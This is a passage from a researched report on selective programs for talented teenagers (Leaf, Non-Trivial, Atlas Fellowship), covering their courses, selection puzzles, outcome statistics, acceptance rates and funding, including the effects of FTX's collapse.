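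Harris then tried courses built on a school subject, starting that autumn with History to Shape History, which attracted few applicants. Harris was pessimistic enough about Leaf to apply for other jobs, but kept planning, and early in 2024 ran three courses at the same time. The Mathematics of Morality drew five times as many applications as Dilemmas and Dangers in AI and ten times as many as the history course. A former student's TikTok video, with 100,000 views, helped all three courses. Harris concluded that courses based on a school subject could grow, although the history course's low numbers suggest that this depends on the subject. Mathematics was an obvious choice for the kind of student Leaf wanted.

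Harris did not report a comparison with narrowly rejected applicants for the online courses. The evidence for them was mostly students' self-reports. After the autumn 2023 course, for instance, students reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the residential students had. Harris had good reason to prefer the online courses because they cost much less, but they had been tested less rigorously than the residential courses.

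### What a Leaf student does

A Leaf course lasts five weeks and takes about five hours a week. Students do readings and exercises in their own time, join a weekly small-group discussion and hand in activities for feedback. They also do a project and can question invited experts. The discussion leaders are students at top universities, and some of them took a Leaf course themselves. In 2024 Harris estimated that former students could lead enough groups for each cohort to be 50% larger than the last, without outside hiring.

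Leaf's flyer for summer 2026 lists four courses for students aged 15 to 19. The list still includes "The Mathematics of Morality" and "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI", along with "Biology for a Better Tomorrow". The fourth course, "Policy, Power, and Progress", replaced the winter's "History to Shape History" and added philosophy to its mix of history, economics and law.

Applicants who do not win a place at Leaf can take a course alone. In 2026, 657 of these independent learners finished a course in the winter and 470 in the summer, more than finished in the selective cohorts. They cost Leaf very little, but they miss the group discussions and feedback.

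Non-Trivial charges no fees. At Leaf, families of accepted students choose between four levels of tuition: free, subsidized, standard and supporter. Those who pay typically give around $200, according to *Do you know exceptional high school students*, a notice both programs used to recruit applicants for 2026. About 40% of families paid nothing that winter.

Leaf has also tried offering more to its best students. After the summer 2025 courses, it invited 1% of the original applicants to continue working with mentors, and they produced 35 project proposals (*What Leaf learned about cost-effective talent development*, 2025). An earlier attempt to place six students in work experience had mixed results. By May 2024, Harris counted one clear success, while one placement had probably left its host organisation worse off and another had never started.

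### How many finished in 2026, and what they thought

The table shows how many students each program accepted in 2026, how many finished, and how likely they were to recommend it, on a scale out of 10. The numbers of students Leaf accepted are estimates based on its acceptance rates.

| Program | Accepted | Finished | Share of accepted | Would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Trivial, Research Foundations | 532 | 417 | 78% | 8.8 |
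| Non-Trivial, summer fellowship | 137 | 125 | 91% | 9.2 |
| Leaf, winter | About 437 | 320 | 73% | 8.6 |
| Leaf, summer | About 483 | 364 | 75% | 8.7 |

Leaf's winter and summer cohorts probably had similar completion rates, although its staff give 87% for the winter and 76% for the summer. The 87% is a share of the 368 students who enrolled, and about one in six accepted students never did. The 76% almost exactly matches the share of all accepted students who completed the summer program, and the winter figure on that basis is 73%.

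There are signs of improvement over the previous summer, however. In summer 2025, a quarter of students handed in one to three of the five activities and then stopped. In winter 2026 only 8% did, according to Smith's *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* (2026). Sam Smith, who leads the courses, attributed this largely to clearer messages to students and a smoother feedback system. These completion rates are impressive for demanding courses that students take on top of school or during their holidays. They are also some of the best evidence that students value the programs, because finishing a course takes more effort than ticking a box on a form.

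The satisfaction scores are harder to interpret. Research Foundations students rated the program 8.4 for satisfaction and 8.7 for being worth their time, and fellows rated theirs 9.0 for good use of time. The fellowship's net promoter score was +75.6. This is the percentage of people who give 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, minus the percentage who give 6 or less, so at least three-quarters of the fellows who answered gave a 9 or 10.

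Students who drop out are less likely to fill in a final survey, which tends to raise average scores. Non-Trivial has some evidence against such a bias in its scores. The share of students who finished Research Foundations rose by seven percentage points between 2025 and 2026, while scores stayed level. If the 2025 dropouts had mostly been unhappy, keeping more students like them in 2026 should have lowered the average.

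Scores like these are most useful for improving the teaching. In 2024 Non-Trivial rewrote three worksheets that helped fellows choose a project, and the rating for worksheets rose from 6.8 to 7.8. But a question about recommending the program may be too general even for that. Harris put much less work into Leaf's 2024 AI course than into the others, yet all of them scored highly, averaging 9.0 among the most involved students. Harris took this as a sign that Leaf could add courses quickly. It could also mean that students enjoy meeting other clever teenagers and give a high score whatever the curriculum.

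Enjoyment ratings also don't measure a program's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A student who gives 10 out of 10 might have found the same ideas a year later at university. Leaf asks students more directly about change. In winter 2026, 82.5% said their views on the most pressing problems had shifted, but the average answer on whether their career plans had changed was only 5.1 out of 10. The average was 4.7 in the previous cohort, and Smith thought it rose partly because the new students had arrived with more open minds, so the course itself may not explain the whole increase.

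### One organisation, two programs

In 2023 Non-Trivial operated under the legal status of its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, a charity that did the same for several effective altruism projects. Leaf was smaller and less secure. In November 2024 its staff warned in *Leaf's past successes and uncertain future* (2024) that they might not be able to continue without new money, although students had completed its courses more than 1,600 times that year. By the end of summer 2025, Leaf had become an American nonprofit and won a grant from Carina Initiatives.

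Non-Trivial needed a new leader at about the same time. McIntyre explained in *Non-Trivial is hiring a new CEO* (2025) that he was leaving to work on AI safety but meant to stay on the board. Carina had promised most of Non-Trivial's budget through 2027, on condition that it had confidence in the next chief executive. The two programs now shared a funder and were looking for much the same students.

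Non-Trivial and Leaf joined up gradually. In the winter of 2025–26 they advertised together but ran separate cohorts, and called a formal integration "one future possibility". By March 2026 they were sharing resources, and Jonah Boucher, Leaf's managing director, was working on strategy for both. By autumn Non-Trivial, the better-known program, was operating under Leaf's legal umbrella, less than two years after Leaf's staff had doubted that Leaf would survive.

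Boucher now leads the organisation full time, with advice from Harris, McIntyre and Joy Weirsum. Smith runs Leaf, and two long-serving facilitators lead and train Non-Trivial's staff. The programs still have separate applications and teach different things. Leaf is for students who want to discuss how a subject they like connects to the world's problems, while Non-Trivial is for those ready to do their own research.

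Students can move from Leaf to Non-Trivial. After the winter 2026 courses, Leaf sent 43 graduates on to Research Foundations. Twenty had never applied to Non-Trivial. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23, but its staff changed their minds after seeing how well those students did at Leaf.

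## How students were selected and who got in

Non-Trivial had rejected those 23 students after an application that takes about 45 minutes. All three programs had thousands of applicants and few staff, and sixteen-year-olds have hardly any record to judge, so the programs relied on puzzles, unusual questions and, at Atlas, interviews.

### Atlas's three stages

In 2023, applicants to Atlas started with a form that took 30 to 60 minutes. Those who did well then spent two to five hours on written answers. Staff interviewed the best candidates by video for half an hour and sometimes called them back for another interview, alone or in a group. On its website, Atlas Fellowship asked for "fresh and weird arguments" rather than polished essays. The first year's process was much the same. In a guide for people promoting the program, Atlas Fellowship (2022) described it as three stages with no essays.

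The short first form saved weaker applicants several hours of writing and staff the work of reading thousands of long answers. But Atlas took late forms until May 14 and wanted the written answers by May 16, so the last people to apply had two days to write them, in a month when many students have exams.

Atlas looked for four traits and thought a promising applicant would probably have at least three. The first was intellectual ability, which students could show with an olympiad medal, original research or a high exam score, such as 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT, the main American university admissions test. The second was agency, and staff wanted to know whether students had taken on ambitious projects of their own. The third was "an affinity for truth", meaning looking for ideas that challenge your opinions and changing your mind when the evidence goes against you. The last was curiosity,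 about anything from statistical mechanics to the customs of medieval Chinese peasants.

Applicants' scores and finished projects give some evidence of their ability and agency, but a form can't show whether they have an affinity for truth, since nearly everyone will claim to welcome criticism. An interviewer has a better chance of judging this by disputing an answer and seeing how the applicant responds. Atlas's interviewers had the opportunity to do so when they asked some students to expand on their written answers and gave others new problems on the spot, in subjects from physics to economics, according to *Atlas Fellowship*, an article by the Perse School in Cambridge. Four of the school's students won places in 2022.

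One of the four remembered having to choose an unsolved problem and describe a first approach to it. Another had to predict the human population in the year 3000, could choose to count "digital people" (brains uploaded to computers), and gave 50 quintillion as an upper limit. In 2023 Atlas's sample question was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of our food or the sound of our music. A good answer might start from what each would require. Enjoying our food probably requires a body with similar chemistry, while hearing our music only requires the ability to sense vibrations, though a creature with that ability might still not enjoy the music.

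Questions like these are hard to prepare for, which is their main advantage. But they have no answer key, so a lot depends on who reads the answers, and a fluent writer can make weak reasoning look like an original argument.

### The opening puzzle

The sample question for the first form was a logic puzzle, according to Lumiere Education's *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow*. Aisha is studying Brett's genes, Brett is studying Carmen's, and Carmen is studying Darius's. Brett has gene A, but Aisha and Darius do not. Nobody knows whether Carmen has it. Is anyone who has gene A studying the genes of someone who lacks it? Applicants could choose "yes", "no" or "can't say".

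It is tempting to choose "can't say", because the information about Carmen is missing. But Carmen either has the gene or lacks it, so there are only two cases to check:

- If Carmen has gene A, then Carmen is studying Darius, who lacks it.
- If Carmen lacks gene A, then Brett, who has it, is studying Carmen.

The answer is yes either way. Aisha is there as a distraction: Aisha lacks the gene, so it makes no difference whom Aisha studies.

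To solve the puzzle, an applicant has to distrust the obvious answer and work through the cases. This takes more care than knowledge, so a student whose school teaches no advanced mathematics can do it. But one such question proves little, because a third of random guesses will be right. It is also a reworded version of a well-known puzzle about married and unmarried people looking at each other, which applicants who like puzzles may have seen before.

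A longer set of puzzles is more informative. *What's really true about intelligence and IQ?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) studied 3,691 adults and 62 kinds of mental task, and found that people who did well on one task tended to do well on nearly all the others. People with high scores also tended to be more open-minded, in the sense of looking for evidence against their own views. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond simple intelligence tests* gives the correlation as 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So a puzzle test may measure a little of the affinity for truth that Atlas looked for.

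Selecting students by puzzles will probably miss agency. Erceg and colleagues found little or no relationship between test scores and either conscientiousness or grit, which is perseverance towards long-term goals. People with higher scores were, if anything, less inclined to believe they could solve society's big problems. Personality predicted almost every outcome in the study better than intelligence did, apart from grades. The participants were ordinary adults who mostly reported on themselves, and the pattern could differ among future researchers. Still, a program that used only puzzles would probably admit some excellent reasoners who don't finish projects.

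### Non-Trivial's brainteasers and Leaf's questionnaire

Non-Trivial's application has about 25 minutes of philosophy and mathematics brainteasers and 20 minutes of puzzles, according to Borderless. Non-Trivial's *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024) advertised sections on probability and game theory. According to Borderless' *Research Scholars Program*, the 2025 selection process also included a semi-finalist stage, where applicants discussed their desire to make a difference and answered critical thinking questions. Applicants did not need a research idea.

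*Non-Trivial Questions* (Manolidis, 2025) describes three brainteasers from a rejected application to that year's program. One, "Racing to the brink", is a game for five applicants. Each player submits a number, and Non-Trivial subtracts the sum of the five numbers from 50. A player's score is their own number multiplied by the remainder, so choosing a larger number also reduces the remainder for everyone.

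If all five players choose the same number, they do best with 5. The total and the remainder are then both 25, and each player scores 5 × 25 = 125. But a player who expects the other four to choose 5 can do better by choosing 15. The total is then 35 and the remainder 15, so this player scores 15 × 15 = 225, while the others each fall to 5 × 15 = 75. If everyone reasons selfishly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose about 8.3 and score about 69 each.

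Manolidis first chose 5, to show altruism, and then switched to 25, to show mathematical ability. The calculation behind 25 in effect assumed that the other four numbers would add up to zero, in which case 25 is the best choice. If all five players had chosen 25, each would have scored −1,875. Choosing the best number requires a guess about what the others will do, so the game can show how applicants think about rivals as well as whether they can do the arithmetic.

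Another question was set in 2045. Applicants had to say whether they would ever let a runaway trolley kill a human worker to save computer copies of human brains, and if so, how many copies it would take. Manolidis in effect answered that no number would be enough. As with Atlas's question about aliens, the staff had to judge the reasoning.

Applicants to Leaf fill in a form that takes about 30 minutes, then complete an assessment that covers puzzles and personality, according to the listing *Leaf Summer 2026*. Smith writes in *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* that the staff select for talent, agency, altruism and honesty. Leaf is more open than the Atlas Fellowship about wanting students who already care about helping others, since Atlas had said it did not test applicants' values. Altruism and honesty are hard to measure with a questionnaire, though, because a dishonest applicant can see which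 answers look good.

### The 99.9th percentile

Non-Trivial's puzzle test comes from SparkWave, a company run by Spencer Greenberg, one of the researchers behind the study of 3,691 adults. Non-Trivial and Leaf reported that the students Non-Trivial accepted for Research Foundations in 2026 had a median score just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, higher than any earlier cohort. Taken literally, this means only about one adult in a thousand would outscore the typical student. Leaf's students averaged the 91st percentile that winter.

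The percentile comes from a comparison with adults who took the test while SparkWave was developing it, as Leaf explained in a funding appeal about its own 2024 students. Greenberg's team may have set the scale much as it did for a related set of tests. For those, Erceg and colleagues gave each adult six or seven tasks, combined the results into one score, and adjusted the scores so that the average American would get 100, as on an ordinary IQ test. About half the participants came from a study-recruitment platform and averaged 100, while the rest came mostly through social media and averaged 121. According to *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the same data, Greenberg used the participants' education levels to estimate the public's average because the group as a whole was more able than the public.

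On a scale like this, the 99.9th percentile is an IQ of about 146. A sample of 3,691 ordinary Americans would include only three or four people at that level. The social media recruits would have added more, but the claim that such scores are one in a thousand then depends on the adjustment for education and the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Astral Codex Ten argued that even respected IQ tests stop being informative above about 135.

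Luck also affects scores. When Erceg and colleagues retested people several months later, the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.76. At that correlation, adults picked from the general public for scoring 146 would average about 135 the next time, which is roughly the 99th percentile. Non-Trivial's applicants are surely abler than the public, so their scores should fall by less, but any program that admits people on a test score will admit some who did better than they usually would. Applicants may also try harder than people taking part in a study. On the other hand, reasoning ability is still growing in the teens, so comparing a 15-year-old with adults is slightly unfair to the 15-year-old. It seems safe to say that the typical student is around the top 1% of adults at this kind of puzzle, though a more exact estimate would be less reliable.

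Exam results also suggest that the students were very able. In its 2024 review, Non-Trivial reported an average SAT score of 1558 for that year's fellows, compared with 1550 for Harvard students. The difference is smaller than the ten-point step between possible SAT scores, and the average covers only 61 fellows. People who did badly may also be less willing to report a score. In Greenberg's data, adults who remembered their SAT score had an average IQ 12 points higher than those who had taken the test but forgotten their score.

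### Acceptance rates

The table shows how many students applied and how many the programs accepted. The 2026 figures come from Non-Trivial and Leaf's joint progress report, the 2024 figures from Non-Trivial's review, and the Atlas figures from Lumiere Education. Leaf's numbers of accepted students are again estimates.

| Program | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 2022 | Over 7,000 | 128 | About 1.8% |
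| Non-Trivial fellowship, 2024 | Over 10,000 | About 150 | About 1.5% |
| Non-Trivial, Research Foundations, 2026 | 3,823 | 532 | 13.9% |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | 3,901 | About 437 | 11.2% |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | 3,580 | About 483 | 13.5% |

The Atlas figure is the least reliable because Lumiere Education gives no source for its numbers. The rate would be 1.5% to 1.6% if only the students who attended were counted. The evidence doesn't support anything more exact than "under 2%", and even that assumes the count of 7,000 applicants is right.

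Non-Trivial's 13.9% acceptance rate is for its entry course. The summer fellowship had 137 places, so if all the fellows came through that winter's course, about 3.6% of the applicants reached the fellowship. That is closer to the 2024 fellowship's rate, but still more than twice as high.

Acceptance rates depend on advertising as well as standards. In Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, Harris counted the students who filled in a consent form after Leaf offered them a place. There were 54 for the summer 2023 residential, or 7% of 758 applicants, and 66 for the history course a few months later, or 43% of 154 applicants. Most of the difference in rates came from the number of applicants. Non-Trivial's experience suggests that a larger applicant pool is not always a stronger one. It received more than 25,000 applications in its first year, according to *Two positions at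 Non-Trivial*, but its highest median puzzle score came in 2026, when it received fewer than 4,000.

Leaf has another reason to want many applicants. Its application form offers them newsletters from six other organisations, including 80,000 Hours, and the winter 2026 round produced about 7,000 subscriptions.

### Overlooked talent and olympiad medallists

Atlas told students from unusual backgrounds not to worry about its list of medals and scores, and said they would do well if they could solve the problems in the application. The best argument for a puzzle test is that a student who has never heard of a mathematics olympiad can still work through the two cases for Carmen. Finding that student may also make more difference than finding a medallist whom top universities already want.

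But students have to hear about a program before they can apply, and well-connected schools have an advantage there. Students at the Perse School, a private school, won four of the roughly 100 Atlas places in 2022. Three heard about Atlas from the assistant director of studies, and the fourth from a languages teacher after taking part in the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Most schools don't have staff who look out for new American scholarships, though all four students may well have deserved their places.

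Non-Trivial recruited directly through competitions, and by the end of 2024 it had partnerships with the International Olympiad in Informatics (a programming contest), the American Mathematics Competitions, a large science fair and the world schools' debating championships. It also sponsored that year's informatics olympiad. An advertisement on a University of Puerto Rico website, UPRM's *$500 Scholarship Opportunity* (2024), promised a "world-class community of olympiad medallists" and others who cared about the world. Of the 37 fellows in 2024 who reported a score in the American Mathematics Competitions, 84% had qualified for the next round. The staff still thought they should have looked for more top scorers on the puzzles, and planned to raise the number from 53 to 100 in 2025.

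Leaf also moved toward recruiting through competitions after its emails to schools brought only 174 applicants in 2022. In 2024 it put people with good connections in olympiads and debating at the top of its list of useful advisers, because competitions bring clever and ambitious teenagers together. Recruiting this way is efficient because the organizers have already done much of the testing, but it favors students whose teachers have already noticed them.

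Many of Leaf's students appear to have been new to the subjects it teaches. Half of its winter 2026 students reported no contact in the previous three months with effective altruism, 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or the blog Astral Codex Ten, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on sources like these. In 2023, 67% of the residential students who filled in the form had already heard the term "effective altruism", as had 41% of the history students. These figures do not prove that Leaf's reach has changed, because students can have heard the term without any recent contact with the material.

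### Countries and family income

Atlas's 2022 students came from 18 countries, and Non-Trivial's 2026 fellows came from 26. Leaf accepted students from more than 30 countries for its first international cohort. With that cohort, the share of accepted students who enrolled fell from 92% to 84%, and time zones made it hard for some to attend the calls.

Language is another barrier. When McIntyre announced the first Non-Trivial fellowship, a reader tried the puzzle quiz and complained that its questions about synonyms were much easier for native English speakers. Leaf requires fluent English for its live discussions, but this requirement rules out many able students in poorer countries.

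About 46% of Non-Trivial's 2024 fellows described themselves as female, non-binary or another gender, and about 14% as Black, Hispanic, American Indian or another ethnicity besides Asian or white. About half of Leaf's students that year were female, and about two-thirds chose an ethnicity other than white.

Much less is known about the finances of students' families. At Leaf, the share of families who paid nothing rose by 15 percentage points in winter 2026. Leaf gave free places to everyone who asked, so this share measures how many families said they needed one, not their incomes.

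The main evidence on Atlas fellows' family finances is a poll in which Vollmer asked who would benefit from a full-ride scholarship, one that covers all the costs of a degree. A fellow shared the results in reply to a critic, who had heard from friends in the program that many fellows had well-off parents who could already pay for college. Between 50 and 60 fellows answered. Seven said their parents were already paying for everything, and nine already had a full ride. Another 36 said a full ride would help their careers or let them take out fewer loans. In a separate answer, 23 said they could go to a better college if money were no concern.

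If the first three answers were alternatives, only about one in seven respondents had parents who paid for everything, which counts against the critic. But the poll has several weaknesses:

- About half of the fellows did not answer, and those with money worries had more reason to take part.
- Another commenter pointed out that fellows might say yes in case the poll led to actual scholarships. The fellow who had reported the results doubted that this was enough to make people lie.
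- Help with a career is useful to rich students too. One fellow whose family could pay for college in full still valued the Atlas money, because it made a gap year abroad possible.
- Nobody asked about family income. A top American university can cost more than $80,000 a year, which is too much for many families who are comfortable by any ordinary standard.

The fellow who reported the poll also counted friends in the program and found 12 who could not easily afford college and five who could. The fellow admitted that this was a small group of people who knew each other. Together, the count and the poll make it unlikely that nearly all fellows were rich, but they barely help in estimating how many were poor.

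### Coaching, cheating and AI

Selective programs attract people who offer to help applicants get in. Lumiere Education published ten tips for Atlas, including training for olympiads and doing independent research, which it sells a program for. It also passed on advice to give vaguely worded questions an interpretation "so unusual that no one expects it". If enough applicants did this, strange answers would stop being a sign of original thinking. Lumiere Education recommended Atlas partly because a place would "add prestige to your college application", although the program's founders wanted teenagers to stop collecting credentials. Borderless, which lists Non-Trivial's programs, advertises its own admissions mentoring on the same page.

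At first, Non-Trivial showed applicants their scores at the end of the quiz, which made it easier to game. The reader who complained about the synonyms also warned that students would try to raise the score for its own sake and speculate about the cutoff.

AI is a bigger problem for tests that students take at home. Atlas chose its first fellows in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but a current chatbot can solve the gene puzzle in seconds and write several pages about aliens and music. An interviewer can ask applicants to explain their answers, but Non-Trivial and Leaf have thousands of applicants and cannot interview them all.

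In 2025 Non-Trivial gave applicants up to 140 characters to write something that a human reviewer would recognize as human but an AI reviewer would classify as the work of AI. Manolidis had an AI write a five-line poem with a hidden message. If you read each word that starts with a vowel as a dot and each word that starts with a consonant as a dash, the lines spell "HUMAN" in Morse code. The answer was ingenious, though it depended on the human reviewer noticing the code. It shows how hard it would be to ban AI outright, since Manolidis came up with the idea even though the chatbot wrote the words.

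For the 2026 course, Non-Trivial excluded applicants for "verified application dishonesty" for the first time. Non-Trivial and Leaf did not report how many applicants this affected or how staff checked for dishonesty. They noted that the median puzzle score rose despite the exclusions. Cheats presumably score well, so removing them should by itself have lowered the median. The rise could be due to stronger applicants or to undetected cheating with AI, which had improved a great deal over the same period.

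Non-Trivial chooses its summer fellows from students who have already taken Research Foundations, which gives it some protection against students using chatbots. A chatbot can fill in a worksheet, but staff see several pieces of a student's work over four weeks, so they have more chances to notice when something is wrong. They can also notice ability that the puzzles missed.

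## Who paid for the programs and what a place cost

In 2026 Non-Trivial spent about $300,000 on a four-week course for 532 students and a summer fellowship for 137. Atlas had spent about $8.1 million on its first year, when 106 students attended its programs in Berkeley and England. Both organisations started with money from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, and the FTX fund ceased to exist within the year.

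### The grants to Atlas and Non-Trivial

Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $5 million in March 2022, a month before the founders announced the program. It intended the money for both scholarships and the summer program, though 100 scholarships of $50,000 would have used all of it. The grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups and conferences, probably because Atlas was too new to receive such a large sum directly. The FTX Future Fund promised another $5 million, so the founders could name two funders when they invited applications.

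The table lists the known grants to Atlas and Non-Trivial in order. The Future Fund's amounts are those it announced, and it may have paid less.

| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $5,000,000 |
| By April 2022 | Atlas | FTX Future Fund | $5,000,000 |
| 2022 | Non-Trivial | FTX Future Fund | $1,000,000 |
| July 2022 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | About $1,005,000 |
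| December 2022 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $1,800,000 |
| April 2023 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $2,000,000 |
| May 2023 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | $315,894 |
| October 2023 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | About $1,264,691 |
| October 2024 | Non-Trivial | EA Infrastructure Fund | About $394,000 |
| April 2025 | Non-Trivial | Open Philanthropy | $916,374 over two years |

The month of Atlas's last grant and the whole entry for the Infrastructure Fund are less certain than the rest because they come from a site that copies funders' databases. The Infrastructure Fund entry is from Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers*.

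Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $8.8 million over 13 months. It gave Non-Trivial about $3.5 million over just under three years, the last part of which must last into 2027. Non-Trivial's largest grant came in October 2023, the month McIntyre advertised two jobs and planned for 700 fellows a year.

By December 2022, Open Philanthropy was describing Atlas's work as "applied research" on how to run large talent searches and scholarship programs. It may have paid for a second year partly because a funder can learn from an experiment even when it goes badly. Good Ventures lists the same grant under growing "the EA community", while Open Philanthropy lists it under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The two communities overlap a great deal, but a parent might feel differently about a program meant to grow one than about a program meant to grow the other.

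### What Atlas received

Sites that summarize tax filings give different figures for Atlas's 2022 accounts. Cause IQ lists income of $6.6 million and spending of $3.5 million, from the return Atlas filed in November 2023. Lucido lists $8.5 million and $8.1 million for 2022, and Impala has the same totals under 2023.

The larger totals are the ones to use for 2022, Atlas's first year, because they fit the 2023 figures that Intellispect reproduces. At the end of 2023 Atlas had $801,349 more than it owed. It had taken in $450,518 more than it spent during the year, so it must have started the year with $350,831, exactly the surplus in Impala's version. Atlas had therefore adopted the larger totals by the time it prepared its 2023 accounts, presumably after amending its first return.

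Scholarships probably account for most of the difference between the two spending totals. Atlas had promised its first fellows around $5 million but had paid out little of it, and the smaller total is too small to include the full amount. The larger total includes $6.1 million in grants, close to the $5.74 million that a critic on the EA Forum calculated in *Atlas Fellowship* by adding up the advertised scholarships and finalists' awards.

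On these figures, Atlas took in $13.2 million in contributions between 2022 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's three grants account for at most $8.8 million, so at least $4.4 million came from somewhere else. Grantable has a list of Atlas's donors, compiled from the donors' own tax filings, but most of them are intermediaries:

- National Philanthropic Trust, which passes on money for donors who often stay anonymous, gave $3.8 million in one year. Open Philanthropy's second and third grants add up to exactly this amount, so it is probably the same money.
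- The American branch of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, gave $3 million. This could be part of Open Philanthropy's first grant, part of the FTX money or a mixture.
- Factor Philanthropy gave $4.1 million over two years and described it only as general support. The original donor is unknown.

### A debate camp and a science quiz

Atlas and Non-Trivial were the largest of several projects for teenagers that these funders supported at about the same time. Another was the Apollo Fellowship, a summer camp that taught ideas related to effective altruism to competitive debaters in high school or their first year of college. Open Philanthropy gave it about $321,838 in four grants, which Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship* dates to July 2022.

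The Prometheus Science Bowl tried to reach students through a hobby they already had. A science bowl is a quiz in which teams race to press a buzzer. Prometheus ran tournaments, mostly over Zoom, at a level similar to the National Science Bowl, the best-known American competition, and added a category on existential risk. Its organizers planned to give a quarter of those questions to AI and a quarter to biosecurity, according to Prometheus Science Bowl, and to divide the other half equally among nuclear weapons, climate change, other risks such as supervolcanoes, and the use of evidence and statistics.

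Open Philanthropy gave Prometheus $85,000, according to Good Ventures, and the Future Fund contributed an amount that neither side has published. Schools paid nothing to enter. Prometheus Science Bowl's *Olympus* describes a national-level final in April 2023 with 48 teams and $25,000 in prize money. Teams had three to five players, so between 144 and 240 students took part, more than Atlas taught in either of its summers. The organizers mainly aimed to make talented students aware of the risks and point them to further reading, although answering a few questions about pandemics doesn't teach a student much about them.

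Prometheus Science Bowl paid for its 2023–24 season with what was left of the two grants and a gift from a private donor, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The organizers later announced that they would hold no tournaments that year, "for various reasons", and did not know whether they would start again.

### When FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. People whom its Future Fund had promised money but not yet paid had to find other funding or stop their work. Kitco's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes one student, Kettnaker, who had until the end of January to replace a lost grant. Kettnaker found no replacement, put the university place on hold and left on February 1.

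Grantees who had already been paid might have to give the money back. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people managing what remains of it (the estate) can try to recover certain payments and share them among the creditors. They can challenge payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing fairly easily. For payments going back two years or more, they usually have to show that the company paid to cheat creditors, or that it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. For FTX the 90 days began in mid-August 2022. A grant paid that spring was outside this period but within the two years, and a donor gets little of value in return for a charitable gift.

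In early February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it. This put grantees in an awkward position even if they thought they had a good legal defense, since the money might have belonged to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does AI safety research, set its grant aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX*, setting the money aside was an easy decision because ARC had spent little of it and had other supporters. ARC's staff thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants.

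Atlas was in that harder position, because it had spent the summer running programs and had promised scholarships to about 100 teenagers. But much of its FTX money had gone through Effective Ventures, which was a much bigger target. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that November that FTX had asked a judge to approve a settlement with the charity's American branch. *Habryka's quick takes* pointed EA Forum readers to the court papers. A commenter who had read them explained that the branch would return everything it got from FTX in 2022, and the estate would drop its claims to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. About $2.5 million of the 2022 money was for Atlas.

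This is half of what the Future Fund had announced for Atlas. The other half may never have arrived, or may have reached Atlas by another route. The settlement does not seem to have left Atlas short of money, as a reply on the same page said there would be no shortfall. Zachary Robinson of Effective Ventures wrote in *EV updates* that its American and British branches had together repaid $26,786,503, equal to all they had received from FTX in 2022. Some of this was the original FTX money, and the rest came from donors who had agreed to its use for the settlement. Robinson did not name the donors, but Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the cost.

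It is less clear what happened to the $1 million announced for Non-Trivial. The commenter's list of projects covered the American branch and did not include Non-Trivial. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) reported that the British branch repaid about $4.3 million. This was roughly what it held when FTX failed, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry*. Open Philanthropy paid Non-Trivial largely in pounds, so any FTX money more likely went through the British branch. If it did, the branch returned an equal amount on Non-Trivial's behalf. But the Future Fund may also have closed before paying the grant.

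Smaller grantees had to wait longer to learn whether FTX's lawyers would pursue them. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and its lawyers pursued the largest first, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a note by Open Philanthropy's legal staff. The lawyers had also told the court that suing many of the small organisations that received FTX money through Effective Ventures would cost more than it was worth. That should have reassured Atlas's fellows, who were one step further from FTX and had received at most $50,000 each. But in February 2026, more than three years after the bankruptcy, a judge was still dealing with the estate's case against a nonprofit called the Goodly Institute, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026).

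Open Philanthropy made its second grant to Atlas a month after FTX failed. The timing suggests that it was partly replacing FTX's funding, although it did not give this as a reason. Its two later grants added $3.8 million, less than the Future Fund had promised. When Atlas closed in November 2023, it gave changes in funding as one of its reasons.

### Carina Initiatives and parents' tuition

Non-Trivial lost its other early funder more gradually. After Good Ventures withdrew from high school programs, Open Philanthropy made the exit grant of $916,374. Spread over two years, this is about $458,000 a year. The previous grant, of about $1.26 million, had lasted little more than a year. Non-Trivial had time to look for other funders, but had less money to spend each year.

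Non-Trivial got most of that money from Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic fund that also supports Leaf. In their 2026 progress report, *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, Non-Trivial and Leaf called Carina their "multi-year anchor funder" but gave no amount. Leaf's finances before Carina are less documented than those of the other two programs. In November 2024 its staff did not know whether they could continue, so any earlier grants evidently gave it little security.

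The arrangement with Carina makes planning easier, but the two programs still rely heavily on one funder, as Non-Trivial did in 2024. Tuition from Leaf students' parents is their one source of income that does not depend on a foundation's priorities. Parents paid a total of $45,000 for the winter 2026 courses and $59,000 for the summer ones. After each cohort's direct costs, Leaf had about $10,000 left from the winter and $19,000 from the summer.

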